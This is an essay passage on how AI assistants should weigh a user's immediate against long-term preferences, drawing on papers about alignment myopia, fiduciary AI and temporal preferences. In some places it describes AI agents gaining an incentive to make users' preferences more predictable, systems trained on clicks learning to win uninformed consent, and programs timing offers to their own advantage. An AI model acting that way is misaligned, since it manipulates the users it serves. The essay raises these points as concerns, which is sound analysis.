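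*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh a person's past, present and future values together, which resembles the weighted sum. It also warns that AI agents may gain an incentive to make users' preferences more predictable. A gym member who never goes is easier to predict than one who goes on some mornings.

### Who chooses the weight?

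Developers of AI assistants already make this choice, often without stating it. Training on users' ratings of single answers gives most of the weight to the acting self. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that these ratings miss slow effects, such as lost skills and dependence on the system.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a grading rubric for answers to users who must choose between something enjoyable now and something better in the long term. An answer that clearly recommends the long-term option gets the ideal score of 0, one that enthusiastically recommends the enjoyable option gets 100, and one that presents both sides without a recommendation gets 50. The long-term option is clearly better by stipulation, so the scoring is reasonable for these cases. But a model trained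 to score well might also recommend the long-term option when the user's present and long-term selves really disagree.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a set of test scenarios in which a user's immediate preference interferes with their long-term goal. The scenarios describe the goal as genuine and give the AI agent a matching aim, so they build in the long-run criterion before the test starts.

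The weight may not be stable. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, had language models choose between earlier and later rewards. Models built for reasoning chose the later options when the prompt emphasized the future, but only partly adapted to who they were deciding for or where that person was. Such an assistant's advice might depend more on the wording of its instructions than on the user's β.

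Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare a system optimizes, over what period and by which values. They don't want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. A separate welfare rule with a visible w would meet part of their request.

Letting users set the weight raises the problem of which self answers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that this phrase can be ambiguous, since a person may judge differently before and after a nudge. Designers are not neutral judges either. In experiments by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, participants restricted other people's choices, and the best explanation was that they wanted others to live up to the participants' own ideals. Similarly, a designer who gets up early to run may think a high w is obviously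 right.

Fiduciary law is one model for judging someone else's interests. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or trustee, owes a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person who relies on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that these duties exist partly because no contract can cover every situation. A gym member, for example, can't specify in advance what the program should do on every possible morning. In Benthall and Shekman's procedure, the designer identifies the setting and the people the system serves, assesses their best interests, and only then builds the system to pursue those interests loyally and carefully.

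This procedure restricts the reasons for choosing w but doesn't determine its value, because assessing the member's best interests already requires a welfare criterion. A trustee with several beneficiaries may weigh their interests unequally, but not out of self-interest or favoritism. Benthall and Shekman discuss this duty toward different people, but it could also apply to the selves of one person. A platform could then give the acting self extra weight because that self bears the effort, but not because that self watches more advertisements.

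They also warn that a system trained to raise some measure, such as clicks, can learn to present itself in ways that win people's uninformed consent. This matters for optional offers, which sort people correctly only if the program doesn't time them to its own advantage. A program that profits from canceled sessions could ask for confirmation at six in the morning, and one that profits from bookings could ask for them late on a Sunday evening.
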